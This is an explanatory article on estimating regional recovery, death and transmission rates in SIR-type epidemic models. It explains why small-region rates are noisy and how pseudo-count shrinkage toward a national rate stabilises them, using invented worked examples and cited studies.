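# Stabilising regional rate estimates in compartmental epidemic models by shrinking them toward a national average

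## Compartmental models and the rates they need

A compartmental model of an epidemic divides a population into groups, such as people who can still catch the disease, people who have it and people who no longer do, and sets the rates at which people move between them. Epidemiologists have used such models since Kermack and McKendrick published theirs in 1927, and forecasters used them widely during the COVID-19 pandemic to project cases for countries, regions and districts. The accuracy of a projection depends on its rates, which are hard to measure in small places.

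In an invented example, a district of 20,000 people has ten active cases, meaning people currently counted as infected. To forecast the next fortnight, the health authority needs a recovery rate, which is the share of active cases that recovers on an average day. Four people in the district recovered in the past week, or about 6 per cent of active cases a day. The national rate, based on tens of thousands of recoveries, is 10 per cent. People in this district may recover more slowly, or three recoveries may have happened to fall just outside the week. Four recoveries are too few to tell which, yet with a recovery rate of 6 per cent the forecast shows a growing outbreak, and with 10 per cent a shrinking one.

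### The SIR model in daily steps

The simplest compartmental model in common use has three groups, and its name, SIR, comes from their initials: S is the number of susceptible people, I the number infected and R the number removed, that is, no longer infected and no longer able to infect anyone. N is the whole population. Two equations drive the model from one day to the next:

new infections = β × (S/N) × I

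removals = γ × I

The transmission rate β (beta) is the number of people one infected person would infect per day if everyone they met were susceptible. Because some of those people have already had the disease, the model multiplies β by S/N, the susceptible share of the population. The removal rate γ (gamma) is the share of infected people who leave the infected group each day. If γ is constant, a person stays infected for 1/γ days on average. *Estimating and simulating a SIRD Model of COVID-19* (Fernández-Villaverde and Jones, 2022), for example, sets γ at 0.2, which corresponds to an infectious period of five days.

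A forecast starts from today's S, I and R. The model computes the day's infections and removals, moves the infections from S to I and the removals from I to R, and starts the next day from the new totals. Every step uses the same two rates, so an error in either compounds over the forecast.

People leave the infected group by recovering or by dying, and the basic model lumps the two together. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *A Time-dependent SIR model for COVID-19 with Undetectable Infected Persons*, defended this on the ground that neither the recovered nor the dead go on spreading the disease. The SIRD model gives deaths a group of their own, D, and splits the second equation in two:

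recoveries = recovery rate × I

deaths = death rate × I

The recovery rate and the death rate add up to γ. Pimentel and Alves (2025), in *Modification of a Numerical Method Using FIR Filters*, showed algebraically that the two models are equivalent once one adds the groups and the rates back together. The split therefore makes no difference to a forecast of infections, but it matters for forecasting deaths.

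Both versions assume a constant removal rate, which implies that somebody infected yesterday is as likely to recover tomorrow as somebody infected two weeks ago. This is untrue of most infections. *Estimation of time-varying recovery and death rates from epidemiological data* (2024) replaces the constant rates with rates that depend on the time since infection, and cites earlier work in which a model of that type followed an epidemic more accurately. With constant rates, the measured γ will depend somewhat on the mix of recent and older cases. A fast-growing outbreak has many recent infections, few of which are about to recover, so its measured γ is lower than it would be if the same disease were in decline.

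### Events over exposure

If removals on a given day equal γ × I, then γ is that day's removals divided by that day's active cases. For a longer window, γ is the total removals divided by the sum of the daily active cases. That sum, E, is the number of case-days, so ten people infected for a week contribute seventy. A region's raw rate is Y/E, where Y is the count of events, here removals.

The invented district's week looks like this.

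| Day | Active cases at start of day | New cases | Recoveries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 70 case-days | 5 | 4 | 0 |

The raw recovery rate is 4/70, or 0.057 per case-day, compared with 0.10 nationally. The raw death rate is 0/70, so a forecast using this rate would predict no deaths, however long it ran.

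If the time of every infection and removal in an outbreak is known, dividing events by exposure gives the value of the removal rate γ that makes the record most probable. *Survival Dynamical Systems for the Population-level Analysis of Epidemics* (2019) gives the log-likelihood of such a record (the logarithm of its probability, given the rates). The only terms that contain γ are the number of removals times log γ, and minus γ times the total time that people spent infected. Setting the derivative with respect to γ to zero gives removals divided by total infected time. With daily counts, the total infected time becomes the sum of case-days.

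The same calculation for β divides new infections by case-days weighted by S/N, because an infected person has fewer chances to infect others when more of the people around them are immune. Nearly everyone in the district is still susceptible, so the weight is close to 1 and β is about 5/70, or 0.071. If 30 per cent of the district had already been immune, the 70 case-days would have counted as 49, and the same five infections would have given a β of 0.102.

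*Pair-based estimators of infection and removal rates for stochastic epidemic models* (2026) states that the removal rate is in principle easy to estimate, and that tens of infectious periods observed from beginning to end should be enough for accuracy. It recommends that outbreak investigators follow a small sample of cases closely for this purpose. Tens of complete cases is a modest number for a country, but the district has seen fewer in its week.

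Forecasters often quote two quantities calculated from β and γ. The basic reproduction number, R0 = β/γ, is the number of people whom one infected person infects in a population where everybody is susceptible. The daily growth rate of active cases early in an epidemic is β − γ. Later, as immunity builds up, β × S/N replaces β in both formulas. The district's raw rates give an R0 of 1.25 and growth in active cases of 1.4 per cent a day, so ten active cases become about twelve in a fortnight. Replacing only the local recovery rate with the national rate of 0.10 lowers R0 to 0.71. Cases then shrink by 2.9 per cent a day, and ten become between six and seven in a fortnight.

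### Where the counts come from

Active cases are calculated from other counts rather than counted directly. Worldometer's *COVID-19 Coronavirus* page, one of the most widely used sources during the pandemic, subtracted deaths and recoveries from total confirmed cases. An error in any of the three series therefore affects the active count and the denominator of every rate.

Confirmed cases depend on how much testing a place does, and Fernández-Villaverde and Jones distrusted them enough to estimate their model from deaths alone. Recovery counts are even less reliable than counts of cases or deaths. Positive tests and deaths are recorded, but a recovery at home is recorded only if somebody follows up with the patient. A spokesman for Washington state told The Texas Tribune that tracking each person daily until they recovered would take a lot of resources, and that the state was not able to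 do it. Texas assumed that patients had recovered after 14 days. Under a rule like that, the estimated recovery rate in a steady epidemic is near 1/14, about 0.07, regardless of the patients' actual health. The COVID Tracking Project's *Annotations on COVID-19 state data definitions as of March 7, 2021* describe 56 state and territorial reporting systems, each built differently, with no federal guidance on how to report. Johns Hopkins University, whose data many researchers relied on, announced in *Recovery data to be discontinued* that it would stop reporting recoveries on August 4 and leave the active-case fields in its daily reports blank.

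Unrecorded recoveries can make the estimated recovery rate much too low, because they are missing from the numerator and the people who recovered are still counted as active cases in the denominator. Solanki, Varshney and colleagues (2021), in *Correction in Active Cases Data of COVID-19 for the US States*, fitted a model to US data and got a recovery rate of 0.015 per day, or an average of 66 days to recover, compared with 0.065 for both Germany and India. The reported number of active cases in Virginia was 530,820, but they calculated that it should have been about 31,237. Their corrected counts can't be used to estimate the recovery rate, because the correction already assumes one (0.048 for every state, after a ten-day delay).

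Jain, Tiwari and colleagues (2021) met a similar problem in India when they built forecasts for Mumbai and the state of Jharkhand in *A Flexible Data-Driven Framework for COVID-19 Case Forecasting*. They obtained recovery periods of more than 50 days in a few districts, an implausible figure that led them to discover a serious gap in reporting. Some authorities also recorded weeks of recoveries on a single day, so the team spread each spike back over the preceding days.

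Even with perfect records, a γ computed from active-case counts is a good guide to how quickly the active count will fall but a poorer one to how long people transmit, because a person may stop being infectious well before the authority closes their case. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones put the infectious period at four or five days and the time until a case resolves at two to three weeks or longer, and their model had trouble fitting the data when it treated the two as the same. Any R0 derived from such a γ has the same limitation.

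### Fresh rates every day

Rates also change over time. Lockdowns lower β, and treatment, hospital crowding and discharge rules affect the recovery rate. When Jain and colleagues fitted their model to Mumbai at three stages of the first wave, the average time from detection to recovery fell from 30 days to 19 and then to 12. They refitted the model to a recent window of data for every round of forecasts so that it would reflect current conditions.

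Chen and colleagues calculated β and γ afresh for each day of the Chinese epidemic in early 2020, from that day's change in the reported counts. They then predicted each rate from its own recent values, using a regression that penalises large coefficients, and ran the SIR equations forward with the predicted rates. Their one-day-ahead errors for confirmed cases were mostly below 3 per cent, except on February 12, when the definition of a confirmed case changed. Pimentel and Alves applied a modified version to the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais, re-estimating the regression after each forecast day.

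China's count was heading for about 80,000 cases, and daily rates computed from counts that large are fairly smooth. Chen and colleagues warned that the equations rest on the law of large numbers and may lose accuracy when few people are infected. In the invented district, the daily recovery rate is zero on three of the seven days and roughly 0.1 on the other four. This variation comes more from sampling noise than from medical causes, so the series gives a regression very little signal to fit.

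### One rate for all, or one for each

A forecaster could give every region the same rate. Statisticians call this full pooling, and it amounts to treating the whole country as a single region. Solanki and colleagues did this with their recovery rate of 0.048, arguing that recovery should not vary much within the United States, and Fernández-Villaverde and Jones did it with γ, which they regarded as mainly biological. The opposite extreme is no pooling, in which each region has its own raw rate, unaffected by other regions. One model can combine the two. Fernández-Villaverde and Jones let β vary by place while holding γ fixed, and *Robust estimation of SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in US counties* (2020) likewise gives each county its own transmission rate alongside a common γ.

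Ferrari, Gerardi and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling provincial Covid-19 epidemic data in Italy*, used the daily-rate method of Chen and colleagues to forecast the epidemic in individual provinces. Training the regression on a province's own history gave results that were not robust, because many provinces had few cases and erratic records. They expected that training it on national data would overstate the epidemic in the centre and south, because the badly hit north would dominate. They instead trained it on the regions whose recent case curves most resembled that of the province's own region. No official source published recoveries by province, so they used the recovery ratio of the surrounding region, which amounts to full pooling within each region.

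Their solution still requires deciding which regions belong together, and it treats a province with thirty cases the same as one with three thousand. Partial pooling instead places each region's estimate between its own raw rate and the national rate, and closer to the national rate the fewer case-days the region has. A simple way to do this is to add invented events and case-days to the region's real ones, in the proportion given by the national rate. This changes the estimate a lot for a ten-case district and hardly at all for a large city.

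## Why rates from small regions are unstable

How far a regional estimate should move toward the national rate depends on how much chance alone could have shifted it. If a region's true recovery rate is θ per case-day and the region accumulates E case-days during the estimation window, it will record θ × E recoveries on average. The actual count, Y, varies around this average. Statisticians usually assume that Y follows a Poisson distribution, which describes events that occur independently of one another at a steady rate.

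### The noise of a raw rate

The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean, so Y has variance θE. Dividing Y by E to get the raw rate divides the variance by E², which leaves θ/E. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the raw rate and the true one:

standard error = √(θ/E)

relative error = √(θ/E) / θ = 1/√(θE)

The relative error depends only on θE, the expected number of events, and halving the error takes four times as many events. The table applies the formulas to four invented regions over one week, each with a true recovery rate of 0.10 per day.

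| Active cases | Case-days (E) | Expected recoveries | Standard error | Relative error | Chance of no recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.120 | 120% | 50% |
| 10 | 70 | 7 | 0.038 | 38% | 0.09% |
| 100 | 700 | 70 | 0.012 | 12% | practically nil |
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 700 | 0.0038 | 3.8% | practically nil |

The invented district with ten active cases would be expected to have seven recoveries in the week if its patients recovered at the national rate, but it had four. A Poisson count with a mean of seven is four or lower 17 per cent of the time, so a district this size with the national recovery rate would have four or fewer recoveries about one week in six.

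A rate can have sampling error even when the authority has counted everybody. For death rates, *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, treats the number of deaths that occurred as one of many that could have occurred under the same circumstances. It derives the same relative error, one over the square root of the number of deaths, and gives a method for calculating intervals around small counts. Applied to the district's four recoveries in 70 case-days, this method gives a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.146 per day, which corresponds to an average illness of between seven days and nine weeks.

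The US National Center for Health Statistics does not publish rates this uncertain. For many years it replaced any death rate based on fewer than 20 deaths with an asterisk. Its newer standard, set out in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts* (Parker, Talih and colleagues, 2023), lowers the minimum to 10 events but also requires the 95% interval to be no wider than 160 per cent of the rate. The district fails both requirements, with an interval 229 per cent as wide as its rate. A forecaster can't leave the rate out, however, because the model's equations need a number.

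Waiting for more data is slow. A relative error of 10 per cent requires 100 recoveries, which would take the district 100 days. Jain and colleagues fitted their Mumbai model to 30 days at a time, which in the district would give about 30 recoveries and an error of 18 per cent. The true rate could also change during the wait, as it did in Mumbai. Death rates are even harder to estimate. If the death rate were 0.001 per day, a region would need 1,000 active cases to expect seven deaths in a week, and its death rate would then be as uncertain as the ten-case district's recovery rate.

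### Extreme rates and zero rates

Suppose every region in a country had the same true recovery rate, 0.10. In a given week, only about one in thirty regions with 1,000 active cases would show a raw rate above 0.107, compared with two in five regions with ten active cases. A slightly larger share of the small regions would fall below 0.093, which large regions would seldom do. Small regions would therefore appear at both ends of a ranking, and someone reading it might look for a medical explanation for differences that arose by chance.

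*The Most Dangerous Equation* (Wainer, 2007) illustrates this instability with US kidney-cancer rates. The counties with the lowest tenth of rates and those with the highest tenth were both mostly rural, in the Midwest, South and West, and often next door to each other. The low rates are therefore not evidence that rural life is healthy. In a county of 100 people, a single death is enough to move the rate from the lowest tenth to the highest.

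Gelman and Price (1999), in *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading*, calculated how much more often small samples give extreme estimates. They used a survey of household radon in 274 US counties, with between 1 and 261 homes measured in each. They took the real sample sizes and a realistic spread of county levels, assumed the two were unrelated, and set a threshold that a tenth of counties would exceed on average. By their formula, a county with one measured home has about a 20 per cent chance of exceeding it, compared with 7 per cent for the best-measured counties. The problem also affected maps of COVID-19. *Follow up on yesterdays posts* (2020) discusses a US county map that plotted high values in very small counties as "zero or low", which hides any real outbreak along with the false alarms.

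With one active case, the raw recovery rate cannot be close to the true rate of 0.10 per day. If the person does not recover within the week, which happens about half the time, the raw rate is zero. If they do recover, it is one divided by the number of days they were counted as active, which is at least 1/7, or about 0.14.

A zero recovery rate distorts a forecast because nobody ever leaves the infected group. With the district's transmission rate of 0.071 and a recovery rate of zero, ten active cases become 26 in a fortnight, and calculating R0 requires dividing by zero. With a transmission rate of zero, the forecast shows no new infections however many people are ill. If a region had no active cases all week, its raw rate is 0/0. Depending on the software, the run stops or the undefined value spreads to every later day and to any national total that includes the region. Replacing the undefined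 value with zero lets the program finish, but any case that later arrives from outside will never recover in the forecast.

### An unreliable denominator

The denominator of a whole population's death rate hardly varies by chance, and Parker and colleagues leave that variation out of their calculations. A recovery rate is different because its denominator, case-days, falls as people recover. A run of early recoveries therefore raises the rate by both increasing the numerator and reducing the denominator. For example, two invented districts each start the week with ten active cases, have no new ones and record four recoveries. In one, all four people recover on the first day, so the district has 46 case-days and a raw rate of 0.087. In the other, they recover on the last day, so it has 70 case-days and a raw rate of 0.057.

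The number of active cases also falls toward zero between waves, so a region can be well measured in January and badly measured in June. Clerical errors matter more when there are few cases. Five recovered patients still listed as active barely change a count of 1,000, but if only five people are really ill, they double the active count and halve the estimated recovery rate.

Some errors remain large even in large regions. Solanki and colleagues judged Virginia's reported count of active cases to be about 17 times too high. On their corrected figures, Virginia would have had some 10,500 recoveries a week, enough to reduce the sampling error to 1 per cent, but the inflated denominator would make the rate 17 times too low. Texas's reported count agreed well with their calculation, Indiana's agreed for a time and then diverged, and the counts for nine states were still largely wrong when they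 wrote. Gigafact's *Are there good statistics about how many people infected coronavirus have recovered* reports that California and Florida decided not to track recoveries. In those states, active cases calculated by subtracting recoveries and deaths from total cases fall only when somebody dies.

When an authority reports recoveries in batches, it distorts both the numerator and the denominator of the recovery rate. If the invented district had posted all four of its recoveries on day 7, its active count would have climbed to 14 by then, and the week would have contained 84 case-days instead of 70. The weekly rate would have been 0.048, and the daily rate would have been zero for six days and 0.29 on the seventh. If the authority had posted them on day 8, the week's rate would have been zero and the following week would have had four recoveries too many.

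To smooth such spikes, Jain and colleagues compared three ways of spreading the backlog over the days since reporting lapsed, using 5,000 simulated series and adjusting the active cases to match. Weighting each day by its cumulative count was the most accurate, with an average error of 4.8 per cent for active cases and 2.5 per cent for recoveries, but equal daily shares did nearly as well (5.2 and 2.5 per cent). The choice of weights seems to matter little. The date the lapse began matters more, and the method assumes that date is known.

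### Overdispersion

The Poisson formula assumes that events are independent, but in an epidemic they often aren't. Families fall ill and recover together, a few people infect many others, and clerks enter backlogged records in batches. This makes counts vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. The overdispersion factor φ (phi) measures the excess, so the variance of Y becomes φθE and the standard error becomes √(φθ/E).

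Batch reporting is the simplest case. If recoveries always reach the register in groups of four, and the number of groups is Poisson, the variance is four times the mean, so φ is 4 and every relative error in the table doubles. The ten-case district's error rises from 38 to 76 per cent. Its chance of a week with no recorded recoveries rises from about one in a thousand to one in six, because fewer than two groups are now expected each week.

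Moran, Trangucci and Madsen (2026), in *Bayesian Inference of Mixing and Transmission Heterogeneity in Stratified Disease Surveillance Models*, estimate how much infectiousness varies between people. They study case counts divided by both area and age group, which leaves many zeros and an occasional large outbreak. They extend the endemic-epidemic model, which predicts each week's cases from a background rate plus the previous week's cases in the same and other groups, by drawing each infected person's infectiousness from a skewed distribution. For norovirus in Berlin, with the average infectiousness set to 1, they estimated a variance of 6.9 (90% interval 5.1 to 9.3), where zero would mean that everyone was equally infectious.

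The endemic-epidemic model attributes all the excess variation to noise in the counts, with variance μ(1 + ψμ) for an expected count μ. The relative error is then √(1/μ + ψ), which never falls below √ψ however large the count. With a constant φ, by contrast, more events always reduce the relative error. On the Berlin data the standard model gave a ψ of 0.31, so an expected count of seven has a relative error of 67 per cent, compared with 38 per cent under a Poisson model. Allowing for differences in infectiousness reduced ψ to 0.19, because some of the apparent noise was superspreading.

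Moran and colleagues also simulated data with known amounts of superspreading and fitted both models. With a true ψ of 0.5 and almost equal infectiousness, the standard model's 90% intervals for ψ contained the true value 90 per cent of the time. This fell to 9 per cent when the variance in infectiousness was 5, and to zero when it was 15. At those two variances, the intervals from their own model contained the true value 88 and 85 per cent of the time. Their model had an advantage because the data were simulated from it, so the experiment indicates how badly the standard model fails if superspreading is present. The Berlin estimates suggest that superspreading is present.

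Superspreading also makes the errors of different regions correlated. One very infectious person can raise the counts of several regions in the same week, and in the model of Moran and colleagues this correlation is never negative. Combining neighbouring regions therefore removes less noise than it would if their errors were independent.

### Counts with no upper limit

The Poisson distribution and the negative binomial, the usual choice for overdispersed counts, have no maximum. This does no harm in a large population, but Moran and colleagues argue that when incidence is high in small subpopulations, it can leave models badly calibrated, meaning that their predicted probabilities do not match how often events occur. They direct this criticism at endemic-epidemic models and time-series versions of the SIR model, in which neither the expected count nor the distribution around it has a maximum.

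If a model predicts 20 infections in a hypothetical group of 30 susceptible people and uses the Berlin value of 0.31 for ψ, it gives a probability of about 17 per cent to more than 30 infections, even though at most 30 people can be infected. The simple formula for recoveries also allows impossible counts. For a single active case over a week, a Poisson distribution with mean 0.7 gives a 16 per cent chance of two or more recoveries.

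The paper predicts a probability of infection for each susceptible person, then draws the number of infections from those still susceptible. It uses a beta-binomial distribution, which allows extra variation but keeps infections from exceeding the number of susceptible people. When fitted to COVID-19 cases in 66 areas and six age groups of Michigan, this model attributed most of the excess variation to differences in infectiousness. The remaining variance in the counts was only 1.14 to 1.76 times that of an ordinary binomial. The paper did not fit an unbounded model to the same data, so how much the limit on infections helped in Michigan is unknown.

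### Faults that survive more data

Sampling noise and zero counts result from having too few events, so adding events from a longer window or from other regions will fix them. This also works under overdispersion with a constant φ, but the same precision then requires φ times as many events. More events do not fix faults in reporting.

Under-reporting need not bias the estimated recovery rate. If an authority detects half of all infections and follows every detected case properly, it records half the recoveries and half the case-days, so their ratio stays the same. The estimated transmission rate β will be too low, however, because the authority also underestimates how many people are immune. In a district where 30 per cent were immune but only 15 per cent were recorded as immune, five new infections in 70 case-days would give a β of 0.084 instead of 0.102, and a hundred times as much data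 would still give 0.084. Trejo and Hengartner (2022), in *A modified Susceptible-Infected-Recovered model for observed under-reported incidence data*, add a fixed unreported fraction to the equations and estimate it with the other parameters. This requires knowing the distribution of recovery times in advance. Moran and colleagues assume complete reporting and call this the most immediate practical limitation of their model.

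Pooling cannot remove an error that the regions share. Pooling toward the recovery rate of 0.015 that Solanki and colleagues obtained from US data would move a county with perfect records away from a sound estimate and toward a bad one. A local error can also make a rate look more precise than it is. If the invented district had 50 recovered patients whose files were still open, its week would contain 420 case-days instead of 70, and its raw recovery rate would be 0.0095. The rate would look six times better measured than it is, so a method that relies on case-days would correct it less.

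## The pseudo-count estimator

A forecaster who wants to steady a region's raw rate can add M invented case-days to the E real ones, together with the number of events that M case-days would produce at the national rate. If θ0 (theta-zero) is the national rate, that number is M × θ0, and the estimate becomes

shrunk rate = (Y + M × θ0) / (E + M)

The invented events and case-days are pseudo-counts, and M is the pooling strength. In a made-up example with a national removal rate of 0.10 per day and an M of 200 case-days, every region receives 20 extra removals and 200 extra case-days, about what a region with 29 active cases would record in a week at the national rate. Later sections cover how to calculate θ0 and choose M.

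The ten-case district had 4 recoveries in 70 case-days. Its shrunk recovery rate is (4 + 20) / (70 + 200), or 0.089, compared with a raw rate of 0.057. If the forecaster keeps the district's own transmission rate of 0.071, ten active cases fall to about eight in two weeks. The raw recovery rate gave twelve, and the national rate gave between six and seven.

The formula also gives usable estimates for the regions where the raw rate failed. A region with no active cases all week gets 20/200, which is the national rate, where the raw calculation gave 0/0. A region with one active case who stays ill all week gets 20/207, or 0.097. If that person recovers on the last day, the estimate is 21/207, or 0.101.

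Splitting the fraction in two turns the estimator into a weighted average:

shrunk rate = w × (Y/E) + (1 − w) × θ0, where w = E / (E + M)

The local weight w is one half when a region has M case-days and approaches 1 as case-days accumulate. It depends only on E and M, so an implausible raw rate gets as much weight as an ordinary one from a region with the same number of case-days. If the district still counted 50 recovered patients as active cases, its w would be 0.68 instead of 0.26, and its estimate would be 0.039.

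### Two regions with the same estimate

Two more invented regions have very different raw rates.

| Region | Removals (Y) | Case-days (E) | Raw rate | Local weight (w) | Shrunk rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 70 | 0.029 | 0.26 | 0.081 |
| B | 560 | 7,000 | 0.080 | 0.97 | 0.081 |

Region A's raw rate is 0.071 below the national rate, and the estimator keeps 26 per cent of that gap. Region B's raw rate is only 0.020 below, but the estimator keeps 97 per cent of the gap. Both regions' estimates are therefore about 0.019 below the national rate.

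At the national rate, we would expect seven removals in Region A in the week, and there would be two or fewer about 3 per cent of the time. In a country with a hundred such regions, about three would have that few every week by luck alone. In Region B we would expect 700 removals, give or take 26, and there were 140 fewer. Luck can't plausibly explain that, so removals in Region B, or the recording of them, really are slower than average, and the estimator hardly changes its rate. Region A may be slower too, but two removals are weak evidence of how much slower.

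After a second identical week, the two estimates would no longer match. Region A would then have 4 removals in 140 case-days, and its estimate would fall to 0.071, while Region B's would stay at 0.080. The two estimates also differ greatly in precision, which affects the intervals around them.

### Gamma prior and Poisson events

The same formula follows in three steps from Bayes' rule, by which the probability of each possible rate after seeing the data is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of the data at that rate.

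It starts with the national prior, the distribution of plausible regional rates before the region's own data come in. A gamma distribution, which covers positive numbers only, suits a rate. With shape M × θ0 and rate M, its density is proportional to

θ^(Mθ0 − 1) × e^(−Mθ)

The gamma distribution has mean θ0 (its shape divided by its rate) and variance θ0/M (its shape divided by its rate squared). Given θ0, choosing M therefore means assuming a particular between-region variance. Setting θ0 to 0.10 and M to 200 implies that 95 per cent of regions have true removal rates between 0.061 and 0.148.

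Next come the data. If Y is Poisson with mean θE, the probability of the observed count, leaving out factors that do not involve θ, is proportional to

θ^Y × e^(−Eθ)

Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents:

θ^(Mθ0 + Y − 1) × e^(−(M + E)θ)

This is another gamma density, with shape Mθ0 + Y and rate M + E. Its mean is (Y + Mθ0) / (E + M), the pseudo-count estimator. For Region A the shape is 22 and the rate 270. A prior is conjugate if updating it with data gives a distribution from the same family. Updating a conjugate prior takes only addition. A forecaster can also use this week's result as next week's prior and, if the true rate has not changed, get the same answer as from both weeks together.

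The Poisson step treats the case-days E as fixed, although they depend on when people recover. This does not matter if the record is complete. Wang and Walker (2022), in *Bayesian Data Augmentation for Partially Observed Stochastic Compartmental Models*, start from the probability of an entire SIR epidemic in continuous time, in which every infection and recovery changes the number infected. Gamma priors then give gamma posteriors. For the removal rate, the number of recoveries adds to the shape parameter, and the total time that people spent infected adds to the rate parameter.

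The result requires the time of every event. When the recoveries are missing, Wang and Walker alternate between simulating a possible set of recoveries and drawing the rates from the gamma distributions that this set implies. Neither derivation allows for overdispersion, so if recoveries arrive in batches, w is too high for the information in the region's data.

### Shares and competing exits

Some quantities in an epidemic model are shares of people and have no time in the denominator. The hospitalised share is the number of cases admitted, h, out of n cases. Here the binomial distribution replaces the Poisson, and the beta distribution, which covers numbers between zero and one, replaces the gamma. If the national share is p0 and the prior is worth K cases, the prior is a beta distribution with parameters K × p0 and K × (1 − p0). The data add h to the first parameter and n − h to the second,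 and the mean becomes

shrunk share = (h + K × p0) / (n + K)

K is measured in people and M in case-days, so a value chosen for one cannot be reused for the other. Suppose Region A had five new cases, one of which went to hospital, and the national share going to hospital was 8 per cent. With K at 100, Region A's raw share of 20 per cent shrinks to 9/105, or 8.6 per cent.

Holsbø and Perduca (2018), in *Shrinkage estimation of rate statistics*, applied this version to reports of violent crime in Norwegian towns, where small towns top the national ranking as small counties topped the kidney-cancer maps. They fitted a beta distribution to all the towns' rates and obtained parameters of about 5 and 917, which in effect added 922 inhabitants to each town, five of them offenders. The rate for Hasvik, which had 1,054 inhabitants and the highest rate in 2016, fell from 0.018 to 0.012. The rate for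 Selbu, which had 4,132 inhabitants and the lowest rate, rose from 0.0017 to 0.0024. The rate for Oslo, which had 658,390 inhabitants, changed by less than 0.00001.

To measure the gain, they took each town's average over several years as its true rate and simulated a year of crime reports 100,000 times. The shrunk rates had a total squared error of 0.00054, 18 per cent lower than the 0.00066 for the raw rates. The simulated towns had stable rates and independent crimes, conditions that favour the method more than an epidemic would.

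Active cases have more than two possible outcomes on any day, because each person recovers, dies or stays ill. The three probabilities must add up to one. The multinomial distribution extends the binomial to several outcomes, and the Dirichlet distribution does the same for the beta. With national recovery and death rates r0 and d0, the estimates are

recovery rate = (recoveries + M × r0) / (E + M)

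death rate = (deaths + M × d0) / (E + M)

Suppose the national removal rate of 0.10 consists of 0.099 for recoveries and 0.001 for deaths. The 200 pseudo-case-days then contain 19.8 recoveries, 0.2 deaths and 180 days on which the person stays ill. If both of Region A's removals were recoveries, its recovery rate is 21.8/270, or 0.0807, and its death rate is 0.2/270, or 0.0007. These add up to the 0.081 in the table, and because the death rate is above zero, the forecast can include deaths. This version also draws each day's exits from the people still ill, so unlike the Poisson version, it never produces more removals than patients.

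The drawback of a Dirichlet prior is that it uses the same M for every exit, and 200 case-days are too few to stabilise a death rate. If one of Region A's two removals had been a death, its death rate would be 1.2/270, or 0.0044, more than four times the national rate. Separate gamma priors allow a larger M for deaths. The shrunk recovery and death rates may then not add up to the shrunk removal rate, so the forecaster should calculate γ as their sum.

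### Transmission

The estimator for the transmission rate β uses new infections and the same S/N-weighted case-days as the raw rate:

shrunk β = (new infections + M × β0) / (sum of I × S/N + M)

Wang and Walker derive both this form and the one for removals. The national rate β0 has to be calculated from case-days weighted in the same way. Otherwise, the prior will be centred on the wrong value in any country with substantial immunity.

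With an illustrative β0 of 0.12 and M at 200, the estimator moves the ten-case district's transmission rate from 5/70 (0.071) to 29/270 (0.107). If 30 per cent of the district were immune, the raw rate would be 0.102 and the estimator would move it to 0.116. The local weight would fall from 0.26 to 0.20, because infected people who meet fewer susceptible people provide less evidence of how readily they transmit.

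A forecaster who distrusts recovery data can apply the same arithmetic to growth in the case count. *Joint estimation of the basic reproduction number and serial interval* (2026) treats each count as Poisson, with a mean equal to the previous count times a growth factor. A gamma prior on that factor is conjugate, so the estimate adds the later counts to the pseudo-events in the numerator and the earlier counts to the pseudo-exposure in the denominator. The calculation needs no active-case count, but converting the growth factor into a reproduction number still requires a value for γ.

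### The log scale

Many fitted models describe regional differences with normal distributions, which would allow negative rates. Working with the logarithm of the rate avoids this. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* gives the general result for a normal prior and normal measurement error, and for log rates it becomes

shrunk log rate = log θ0 + w × (log raw rate − log θ0), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

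Here τ² is the between-region variance of the log rates, and σ² is the sampling variance of the region's own log rate, roughly one divided by its number of events. The local weight is still the share of the final estimate that comes from the region's data. The gamma prior with 20 pseudo-removals corresponds to a τ² of about 1/20, or 0.05.

For Region B this gives 0.081, as before. For Region A it gives 0.089, because two removals imply a sampling variance of 1/2 and so a local weight of only 0.09. The low count that made the raw rate low also raises the estimated variance. Using the seven removals expected at the national rate restores the local weight of 0.26, but the estimate becomes 0.072 because averaging logarithms gives a lower result than averaging the rates themselves. The normal approximation is poor at counts this small, and it fails when there are no removals, since zero has no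 logarithm. The advantage of the approximation is its flexibility. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* shows how to shrink toward a regression line instead of a single average, which the pseudo-count formula can do only if every region has its own θ0.

### From Laplace to Stein

Pierre-Simon Laplace used the simplest version of the estimator two centuries ago. He assumed that an unknown probability was equally likely to have any value from zero to one, and found that after n successes in a row the probability of another is (n + 1) / (n + 2). This rule of succession amounts to adding one invented success and one invented failure to the data. Laplace counted 1,826,213 sunrises in five thousand years and put the odds of another at 1,826,214 to one. He added that the odds were far greater for anyone who understood what governs the days and seasons. Such a person has a better prior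 than one success and one failure, and so does a forecaster who knows the national rate.

Later writers changed the constant. *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling* traces additive smoothing, which adds the same constant to the count of every possible outcome, to Lidstone in 1920, Johnson in 1932 and Jeffreys in 1948. Lidstone and Jeffreys both recommended a constant of 1. Language modellers adopted the method because most sequences of words never occur in a given text, and raw frequencies would give those sequences a probability of zero. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* describes the method as pretending that each sequence occurred slightly more often than it did, usually by between zero and one.

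Charles Stein derived shrinkage without a prior. In *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, Stein (1956) considered several unknown means, each measured once with normal error of variance 1. The usual estimate of each mean is its own measurement, but Stein proved that for three or more means, a single other estimator has a smaller expected total squared error whatever the true values are. Five years later, in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, James and Stein gave an explicit formula, which multiplies every measurement by 1 − (p − 2)/S, where p is the number of means and S is the sum of the squared measurements. The expected total squared error is p for the usual estimates. For the new ones, it is 2 if all the true means are zero, and it rises toward p as they move away from zero.

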